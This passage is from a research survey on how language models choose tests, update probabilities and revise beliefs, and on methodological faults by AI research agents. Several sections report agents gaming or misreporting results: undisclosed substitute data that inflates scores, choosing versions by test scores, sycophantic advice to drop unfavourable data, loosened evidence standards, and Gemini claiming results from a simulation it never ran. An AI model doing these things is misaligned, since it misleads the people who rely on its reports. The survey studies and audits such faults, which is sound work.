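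Players also failed because they never considered the right kind of rule, and careful testing can't find a rule that is never considered. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about the words themselves, for example that they all began with the same letter. This figure overstates the link between such guesses and failure, because lost games last longer and so allow more guesses.

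In both the number games and the word games, models that test examples outside their guessed rule tend to do better, but even the best models fail about a quarter of the time. The number games also provide evidence that this kind of testing causes the improvement, because changing the instructions changed the results.

The two studies got different results for reasoning. Switching it on lowered the ratio in all three Qwen3 models, but several of the strongest reasoning models in the word games mostly tested cases that their guesses ruled out. GPT-5.2-Chat ran nearly three such tests for every positive one. The studies used different models as well as different games, so we can't tell which made the difference, but the results show that not every language model favors confirming tests.

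### Hypotheses of no effect

Platt's method needs a list of rival hypotheses, and in most studies one obvious rival is that the expected effect doesn't exist. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, examined how often models propose this rival. They used a language model to extract the puzzle, background and hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They then gave each puzzle and its background to 26 models, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the preprint contained.

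In a survey, 6,749 scientists were asked about hypotheses that models had drawn from their own papers, and 5,259 gave usable ratings of qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The result about null hypotheses comes from a text classifier for predictions of no effect or no difference, not from these ratings. The researchers wanted to count only cases in which the authors expected no effect, and to leave out the formal null hypothesis that a statistical test requires.

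In one example, the puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over about six months affects their feelings toward the opposing party. The authors predicted no change, because such feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would make people feel warmer toward that party.

The authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers whose authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. The gap remained when the models received the papers' introductions without the sentences that revealed the hypotheses. It also appeared in journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint.

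The comparison somewhat favours the authors. They often had preliminary results and wrote their papers after doing the work, so some of their null hypotheses may reflect hindsight. Null hypotheses are also rare among both authors and models, so the difference is less than one paper in a hundred. Still, it suggests that a scientist who wants a model to consider "no effect" should ask it to.

Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this habit from a literature that contains few null results. Training models to follow instructions and please users may add to it, but the evidence is mixed. In two of three pairs, the model with this training proposed far fewer null hypotheses than the version without it, but in the third it proposed slightly more.

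### From games to real data

The games isolate the choice of test. The feedback is a single word, so the model has no statistics to compute and no long output where it could overlook something. The model also has to state its guess, so researchers don't have to infer it from a trace, as they do with the untested claims in Corral's runs.

The games also make the model choose between running another test and committing to an answer. An ordinary agent loop doesn't force that choice, so a model that chooses good tests when a game demands them may still submit a laboratory result without running any.

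Klayman and Ha list other simplifications in games of this kind. The games assume error-free feedback, so one unexpected answer is enough to refute a guess. In a laboratory, an unexpected result might come from a loose cable, and the scientist has to decide how much weight to give it, which is a separate skill from choosing the test. The games also treat every wrong rule as equally wrong, whereas Chauhan's drag agent reported the wrong law but made predictions that were good enough for some purposes.

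A test in these games uses up only a turn, while an agent identifying ions can run out of sample. Choosing experiments well matters more when they are limited, and even a recent model can choose badly, as GPT-6 Astra did in SciGame's altered worlds. Astra may just have covered the range of possible inputs poorly, so the result doesn't show that it was looking for confirmation.

Jhaveri and colleagues leave to future work whether their training helps in scientific discovery or in tasks that involve planning and tools. Think-in-Opposites would be easy to add to a scientific agent's prompt, but its success in the number games is weak evidence that it would help such an agent, because an agent with real data has to work out which features could matter before it can test their opposites.

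## Updating a probability or withdrawing a belief: tests against a known correct answer

In the number and word games, one answer can refute a guess. Most scientific results only make a hypothesis more or less probable, so a model can err by changing its belief too little or too much. To detect these errors, several groups have built problems in which Bayes' rule or a set of logical rules determines how much the belief should change.

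### Coin flips

In the 1960s, psychologists showed people poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and asked after each chip how likely each bag was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave language models a similar task with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ heads in $t$ flips the probability that the next flip lands heads is

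$$\frac{n+1}{t+2}$$

Eight heads in ten flips give 9/12, or 75%.

The seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually moved their estimates in the right direction over 100 flips. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

Part of the overshoot may come from how the question was asked. The prompt told the model to predict the next flip, and the researchers treated the probability it assigned to "heads" as its belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that had estimated the bias perfectly could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" and look overconfident.

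### Invented proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other, whether they match Bayes' rule, and whether any errors lead to worse experiments.

The consistency test used forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. Any close below $140 is also below $150, so a bettor could use these numbers to win money from the model whatever happened. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, the models were usually inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in one conversation, Gemini was inconsistent in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. The count is strict, because a mismatch of one percentage point counts as much as one of fifty.

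For the comparison with Bayes' rule, the researchers invented proteins, so that a model could not remember anything about them. The prompt states how each protein's properties are distributed, how probable each protein is at the start and what the experiments found. The model then gives a probability for each protein. The researchers measure its distance from the correct answer by the KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the correct probability of protein $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's,

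$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly.

In one example, four proteins were equally likely and a single measurement practically ruled out two of them. It was 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so their correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It picked the right protein, but at odds of less than 2 to 1. Its divergence was

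$$0.967\ln\frac{0.967}{0.643}+0.033\ln\frac{0.033}{0.357}\approx 0.32$$

With reasoning switched on, it gave the correct probabilities.

None of the five models that ran without reasoning (Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6) updated accurately, and the weaker ones did little better than guessing. A Bayesian program that chose its own experiments ended up giving the true answer over 30 percentage points more probability than any of these models did. With reasoning turned on, the three models that support it reduced their divergence on the simpler protein problems almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program.

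In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. The table shows one case with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

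With reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, described running one and reported results, although it could not run code. When told not to simulate, it reasoned roughly and assigned zero probability to two hypotheses that were still possible. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The KL divergence penalises this error heavily and is about 4.9 here. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation.

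Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. Their evidence supports this for problems that someone has turned into a probability model. The prompt gave the probability of each result under each hypothesis, so the AI only had to calculate. In a laboratory, working out those probabilities is much of the difficulty.

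### Real evidence about genes and drugs

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested that judgment with a benchmark, EDB-Bio. They built it from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need for growth, and which genetic variants accompany which human traits.

For each case, the researchers hide one real measurement and turn it into a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. They then give the model up to 16 short summaries of other real results and ask it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. For a drug, the summaries might include results for the same drug in other cells, drugs that work in a similar way, and unrelated controls. The selection is artificial because the researchers deliberately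 mixed relevant and irrelevant results, varied how much useful evidence each case had, and made half of the hypotheses true.

Nobody can calculate the correct probability for a single case of this kind, but over thousands of cases, hypotheses that a model gives a 70% probability should turn out true 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average of $(p-\theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the hypotheses given those probabilities were true. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

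| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, states a probability | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

The frontier models could distinguish more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were so far off that always answering 50% would have scored better. The researchers also trained versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0, on 32,000 cases from each field. The version that states a probability received a reward of $1-(p-\theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The expected reward is highest when $p$ equals the probability that the hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis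 is true 70% of the time, for example, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)^2+0.3p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0.7$.

The comparison puts the untrained models, whose probabilities were mostly too low, at a disadvantage. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements showed a significant effect, and cells depended on the gene in about 10% of the gene tests. A model could reasonably start from those rates, but the benchmark made half of its hypotheses true. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises a probability of 9% to about 50%, and one of 50% to about 91%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the base rate may not be the whole explanation.

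To separate the response to evidence from the starting point, Igoe and colleagues measured how much each new result changed the log odds:

$$w=\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means overreaction. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so when it moved from 50% to 80%, it should have moved only to about 54%. The frontier models also overreacted, though less. The Ibis0 version that states a probability reached 0.89, but that figure excludes the 68% of its updates that left the probability unchanged. Random variation in the models' answers makes overreaction look worse than it is.

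The Ibis0 classifier, which outputs a number directly, had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41. On genetic associations, it gave the correct verdict a 73% probability before it saw any evidence, and seeing 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points. Its good score on these questions came mostly from what it had learned in training.

Training carried over only partly to new fields. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling hypotheses apart. Even the calibration improvement may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every field.

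### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues also hid the results of 16 experiments and had each model choose which one to reveal. They measured the reduction in uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. The best directly prompted model gained 0.062 bits from its first choice, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice.

A more elaborate method gained 0.155 bits. For each candidate experiment, it simulated one result that supported the experiment's own hypothesis and one that didn't, and measured how each result would change the Ibis0 classifier's belief. It then picked the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. A gain of 0.155 bits is like moving from 50% to 73%, and 0.062 bits is like moving from 50% to about 65%.

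This 2.5-fold advantage probably overstates the method's benefit, because the classifier that guided the choices also measured the gains. The method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 when measured by the probability given to the correct verdict as results came in. The Ibis0 version that states probabilities was well calibrated, but when the researchers simply asked it to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other prompted models.

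### Facts that should overturn a conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses rules with exceptions instead of probabilities. In default reasoning, a rule holds until an exception defeats it, as when we learn that a bird is a penguin and stop concluding that it flies. In inheritance reasoning, members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The questions use made-up words, such as "Kitylu", so models can't answer from memory. Models receive one fact at a time in each conversation, and software works out whether the conclusion now holds, fails or is undetermined.

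The researchers looked at cases where a model had answered yes and then received a new fact. They counted it as confirmation bias if the model was more accurate when the fact supported the conclusion than when the fact weakened it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 changed its answer from yes to no in only 3.5% of the cases that required it.

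Some of the 17 biases are tiny. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode counts as biased on default reasoning with a gap of less than one percentage point. The name "confirmation bias" is also debatable, because the test can't distinguish a preference for supporting evidence from a tendency to repeat the last answer. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every fact that required a change.

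After each update in default reasoning, the models also labelled the new fact as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the weakening facts but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20% of those cases. This resembles the ester run, in which the agent noticed a contradiction and submitted its answer anyway. However, "weakened, but still yes" is a good answer in ordinary speech, so some models may have interpreted the rules differently from how the marking software applied them.

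The results also depend on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked first about the new fact's effect, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in spotting weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%. Reasoning before answering cut Qwen3-32B's gap on default reasoning from 67 percentage points to about 1, but GPT-5-mini also reasons first and its gap was 67 points.

### Withdrawing support without contradicting the conclusion

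Suppose a chemist believes that a solution is acidic because of a pH reading, then learns that the meter was broken. The chemist has lost a reason for the belief but has no evidence that the solution isn't acidic. If litmus paper had also turned red, the chemist could keep the belief.

Logicians distinguish this from learning that the belief is false. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard account, known from their initials as AGM theory, in 1985. Contraction removes a belief without adding its opposite. Revision adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. For a set of beliefs $K$ and a new belief $p$, one can define revision in terms of contraction:

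$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

This means removing the opposite of $p$ if it is there, then adding $p$. Both operations should keep as many of the other beliefs as possible.

Belief-R, an earlier test introduced by Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) in *Belief Revision*, checks whether models give up a conclusion only when new information casts doubt on it. One example states that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The correct conclusion is that she will study late there. If the model is then told that she will study late there if the library stays open, the conclusion should become uncertain. If it is instead told that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion should stay. Among about 30 models, those that were good at changing their answers when needed were often bad at keeping them otherwise.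 The correct answers came from human judgment, since in strict logic the conclusion still follows in both cases.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested more directly how models respond when support is withdrawn. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if no candidate has priority. Candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

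The ten open-weight models always got the initial choice right. The table shows their average accuracy after the withdrawal on this task and three others, both when they answered directly and when they first wrote a brief line of reasoning.

| Task | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
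| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| Tracking changing facts (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |

Except on the task of tracking facts, the models were on average worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. In some responses to the candidate task, the model seems to have ruled out a candidate when only its priority had been withdrawn. Individual models differed widely. When the choice should have stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B kept it 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%. On the logic problems, many models were also wrong before anything was withdrawn, so the withdrawal did not cause every later error.

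Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on questions whose answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Training on a task raised that accuracy by 32 to 53 points on average, depending on the task, but training on the candidate task raised it by 2 to 6 points on the other three. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or just the patterns of each task.

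### Where the results disagree

In DERELAB, most models were worse at dropping a conclusion than at keeping one, while in three of the four retraction tasks the models were on average worse at keeping one. The difference may come partly from the models, since the studies share few of them, and partly from the tasks. In the candidate task, the message names the reason for the earlier answer, which could suggest that the answer was wrong. In DERELAB, the model may have to follow a chain of rules to see that a new fact matters. Models may therefore respond more to how plainly a message challenges their answer than to what the evidence still supports. Neither study tested this explanation.

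Reasoning also helped more in some studies than in others. It was nearly enough to solve the simpler protein problems, where the prompt supplied every number the model needed. It helped less on EDB-Bio, where a model has to judge how relevant a result in one cell line is to another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were poorly calibrated there even at a high reasoning setting. After training, the Ibis0 version that answered immediately did slightly better than the one that reasoned first.

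Most of these tests put the evidence in the prompt, in short statements that the model can hardly overlook, and then require a verdict. Filbry and colleagues and Igoe and colleagues also let models choose experiments, but only in simulations or from a list of existing results. A scientific agent has to find the relevant result in a long history of its own tool calls, and in an ordinary agent loop it never has to state a probability. A researcher could stop a run after each measurement and ask for the odds on every hypothesis, but asking might change what the agent does next, as the order of the questions changed the answers in DERELAB.

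## Data analyses that leak test data or keep only favourable results

When a prompt supplies the evidence, a model only has to judge it, but an agent that analyses data also produces the evidence, usually a test score or a p-value. The agent can make that number worthless by letting information from the test data leak into the model under test, or by running many analyses and reporting only the one that gave a favourable result. In either case the write-up may look sound, and a reader who updates on the number as Bayes' rule requires will still be misled.

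### How leakage inflates a score

A machine-learning analyst fits a model to a training set, compares versions of it on a validation set, and measures the final version once on a test set. The test score tells us about new cases only if the model has had no contact with the test cases. Data leakage is any route by which it does. Suppose that copies of a fraction $d$ of the test cases have slipped into the training set, and that the model has memorised them. If its accuracy on new cases is $a$, the test will show

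$$d+(1-d)\,a$$

With $a$ at 70% and one test case in ten duplicated, the score comes out at 73%.

A variable can leak too. A model meant to predict, on admission, whether a patient will die in hospital should not use the length of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends.

Some leaks have little effect on the results. Across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found effects on the AUC ranging from less than 0.005 to more than 0.07 in extreme cases where the model could memorise test cases. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured five kinds of leak on eight datasets. The worst three raised the AUC by 0.015 to 0.024 on average, which would not make a reader suspicious. One of the three was choosing the input variables by how well they predict the outcome in the whole dataset, including the test cases.

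### Twenty tests and one result

If there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Twenty independent tests of this kind will produce one false positive on average, and have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A reader who sees only the significant result can't take the other nineteen tests into account, and so can't distinguish a false positive from a real finding. By Mayo's standard, the claim has not passed a severe test, because the search would probably have produced a significant result even if every effect were zero.

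The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025 in each of twenty tests brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. But this works only if whoever applies it knows how many tests were run. Analyses of the same data also tend to overlap, which usually makes the true uncorrected chance lower than 64% and harder to calculate.

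Picking the best of several test scores has a similar effect. Suppose five methods are all 80% accurate, and each is tested on 1,000 cases. Each score will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the five will be 1.5 points too high on average. With 10,000 cases the excess is about half a point.

### A made-up task for two automated researchers

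Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems could not already know any results for it. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. For example, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to develop a method that predicts which rows the rule accepts.

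To detect peeking, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set at random. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so a score obtained without peeking should not exceed 80% or 70%, respectively, on the full test set. A method with access to the test labels can memorise the flipped ones and score higher.

The study found that neither system peeked at test data in any of its 20 runs. But five runs of The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit, three of them with a score of 100%, because the system had used only part of the supplied data or had made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, one of which scored 71% against a limit of 70%, a gap that chance alone could produce on a sample of 1,000 cases. Neither of those two papers disclosed the change of data, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. In a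 talk on the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that such systems do peek at test data, which contradicts the paper. Checking scores against the limit can rule out only large leaks, because it would miss one that lifted a weak method from 60% to 69%.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers had each one pick four datasets from a list of twenty, using random names to hide the datasets' difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty until the researchers added the best known score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The easiest level then made up 47% of its choices, up from 18%. Choosing easier datasets makes a method's raw accuracy look better, but a high existing score is also harder to beat,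 so the preference isn't clearly self-serving. In a similar test with two equally valid measures of accuracy, the systems chose arbitrarily but showed no sign of picking whichever measure made their results look better.

The clearest fault was choosing between versions of a study after seeing their results. Both systems run several versions, and a language model then picks the one to develop or report. The researchers took five versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They swapped the test scores so that the version with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked the system to pick again.

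| Version picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, the swap would not have changed which version they chose. A person who saw a version do well in validation and badly on the test might also avoid it, suspecting that something had gone wrong. But a test score that helped to choose the version is no longer an independent measure of it. Much of the problem comes from the scaffold, which shows the test scores to the model that chooses. Developers could fix this by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

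### Why leaking solutions score higher

Those two systems used models from 2025 or earlier. An October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks found that most of the agents' solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even when the agents used stronger models or more elaborate scaffolds. Leakage was associated with higher reported accuracy. These findings come from SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries that include no figure for "most" and no explanation of the link between leakage and accuracy.

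*LeakBench* (2026), an experiment on medical records, suggests an explanation. In it, a simple program built a predictive model by adding whichever variable most improved the validation score, and it picked variables that would not be available when a doctor needed the prediction. A leaking variable carries information about the answer, so any search for accuracy will tend to find it. The validation score doesn't expose the problem because the validation set contains the same variable. On data from several hospitals, one model scored 0.28 with leakage and 0.14 without it on a measure of how well it found rare cases without false alarms. All four language models in the study also used leaking variables, whether or not the prompt pressed them for accuracy.

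Stronger models seem to avoid some leaks. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models and predicted how well they would score. Neighbouring periods in the data were nearly identical, so an agent that set aside random periods for validation was checking its model on near-copies of the training data. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent predicted a score more than 0.2 above the one it got. In the main comparison, agents built on Claude Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of 35 runs, compared with 5 runs for Opus and none for Fable. Several Opus and Fable agents spotted the leak and kept neighbouring periods apart. When the prompt prescribed a gap between training and validation periods, no prediction was more than 0.049 too high, so the agents could validate their models soundly when told how.

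An agent can also catch a leak when a score looks too good. *AdaPRA* (2026) pairs a data-science agent with a second agent that reviews its work against a list of criteria, one of which is to investigate suspicious scores. On a task with radar images of icebergs, the validation score improved by 57% although the model had not changed. The agent looked for the cause, found a leak and removed it, and the score returned to a plausible level. A leak that improved the score by only two percentage points would probably not have prompted that search.

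Agreement with a published result can hide a fault in an analysis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to reproduce a paper on classifying electrical pulses. The agent generated its own pulses from a formula, with different settings for each class, then added noise. Fitting the same formula to the noisy pulses raised accuracy from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the improvement in the original paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation. The benchmark's designers call this a leak, although the fit used only the pulses and not their labels. The agent had built data on which the method could hardly fail, so the improvement is not evidence that the method works on real pulses.

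### Agents that are nudged towards a result

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped people run A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended ways to reach a positive result, such as removing the data from unfavourable days. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, but doesn't report how many sessions there were.

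*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested whether two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, would produce more favourable results when told to select them. The agents analysed social-science data to test a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. In 20 runs each, the prompt told them to try several defensible analyses and select the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but both differences were within the margin of error.

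Claude Code nevertheless reversed its verdict on the hypothesis. It mostly kept its calculations but relaxed its standard for what counted as support, so a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed the change in its conclusions. In one run, it relied on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10, which it called "the largest negative point estimate". In 5 runs, compared with 1 before, Codex adopted a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two tests was significant. Such a rule can nearly double the chance of a false positive, but a difference of four runs could be luck.

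Even an honest user can nudge an agent toward a particular result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that a researcher may ask in good faith for alternative analyses to check robustness, and mention the expected result. An agent that then adjusts the sample or the variables until it gets that result can describe the search as a robustness check.

### Human analysts do the same

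People made these mistakes long before agents did. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider leakage a pervasive cause of results that others can't reproduce (*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*). *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports that by 2023 they had found 294 published papers, across 17 fields, with results invalidated by leakage. By mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Selective reporting is also common. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists published by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in 2012, about four in ten admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this would affect the results.

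This evidence shows that people commit these faults too, and language models may well have learned some of them from human code and papers. It doesn't show that agents are no worse than people, because the 648 papers are a count of known cases with no total to divide by, and the survey recorded whether people had ever done something, not how often. To compare the two, someone would have to give people and agents the same data and look for the same faults. Selective reporting may be uncommon in agents' finished papers, since an LLM judge in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recorded it in only 5% of its checks on papers written by agents.

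An agent that is no more biased than a person can still do more damage because it can run many more analyses. The A/B testing paper notes that analysts' time once limited how many comparisons anyone could try. If the tests are independent, an analyst who has time for three analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 14% chance of at least one false positive, while an agent that runs a hundred is almost certain to get one.

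### Looking at the logs and the code

Agents have one advantage over people here because their software can record every analysis they run. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much that record helps detect faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half of them with the fault, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each project as faulty or not. They gave the model either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

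| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. This is partly because of the experiment's design. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper would have contained no trace of the fault for an auditor to find. Real leakage might show up in a paper as an implausibly high score. The comparison also gives the logs and code together, so we can't tell which helped more.

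Even with the full record, the auditor missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of those the auditor flagged would have it. This accuracy is good enough for deciding which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting a paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system has produced.

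Other checks rerun the agent or change its data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues perturb the dataset to see whether an agent can still tell signal from noise. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes selective replay, a method that detects when a coding agent has reported results selectively and corrects the p-values. According to the paper, agents sometimes show caution about p-hacking, the search for a significant result, but this caution gives no statistical guarantee.

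## Research papers written by agents, judged by experts and by other agents

An auditor with the logs and code can often tell whether an agent ran the analysis it reported. It is harder to judge whether the experiment was worth running and whether the conclusion follows from it, because an open research question has no answer key. To address this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that human researchers had just investigated in papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

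### Two unpublished questions

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that a researcher can adjust individually by changing the model's parameters. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use TabPFN's inner workings to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

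Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for renting processors, and open access to the web. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

| Expert's score | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
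| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on traits, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits. He also thought the paper's main measure might be circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the model by counting words typical of that trait, so a change in vocabulary could be mistaken for control over personality.

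Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most to its conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work. The agent had tried a few such signals and found that none did. Nguyen called the inference a "proof by example" fallacy, though he accepted the experiments because those particular signals do fail in his own experience. The agent also offered a simpler alarm based on the model's outputs, but its AUC fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones.

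Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors.

### Caveats in place of a new experiment

The agents could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a second agent that saw only the finished paper. The second agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the experts made later, including that the traits were hand-picked.

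The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the task could not be done. The traits agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours.

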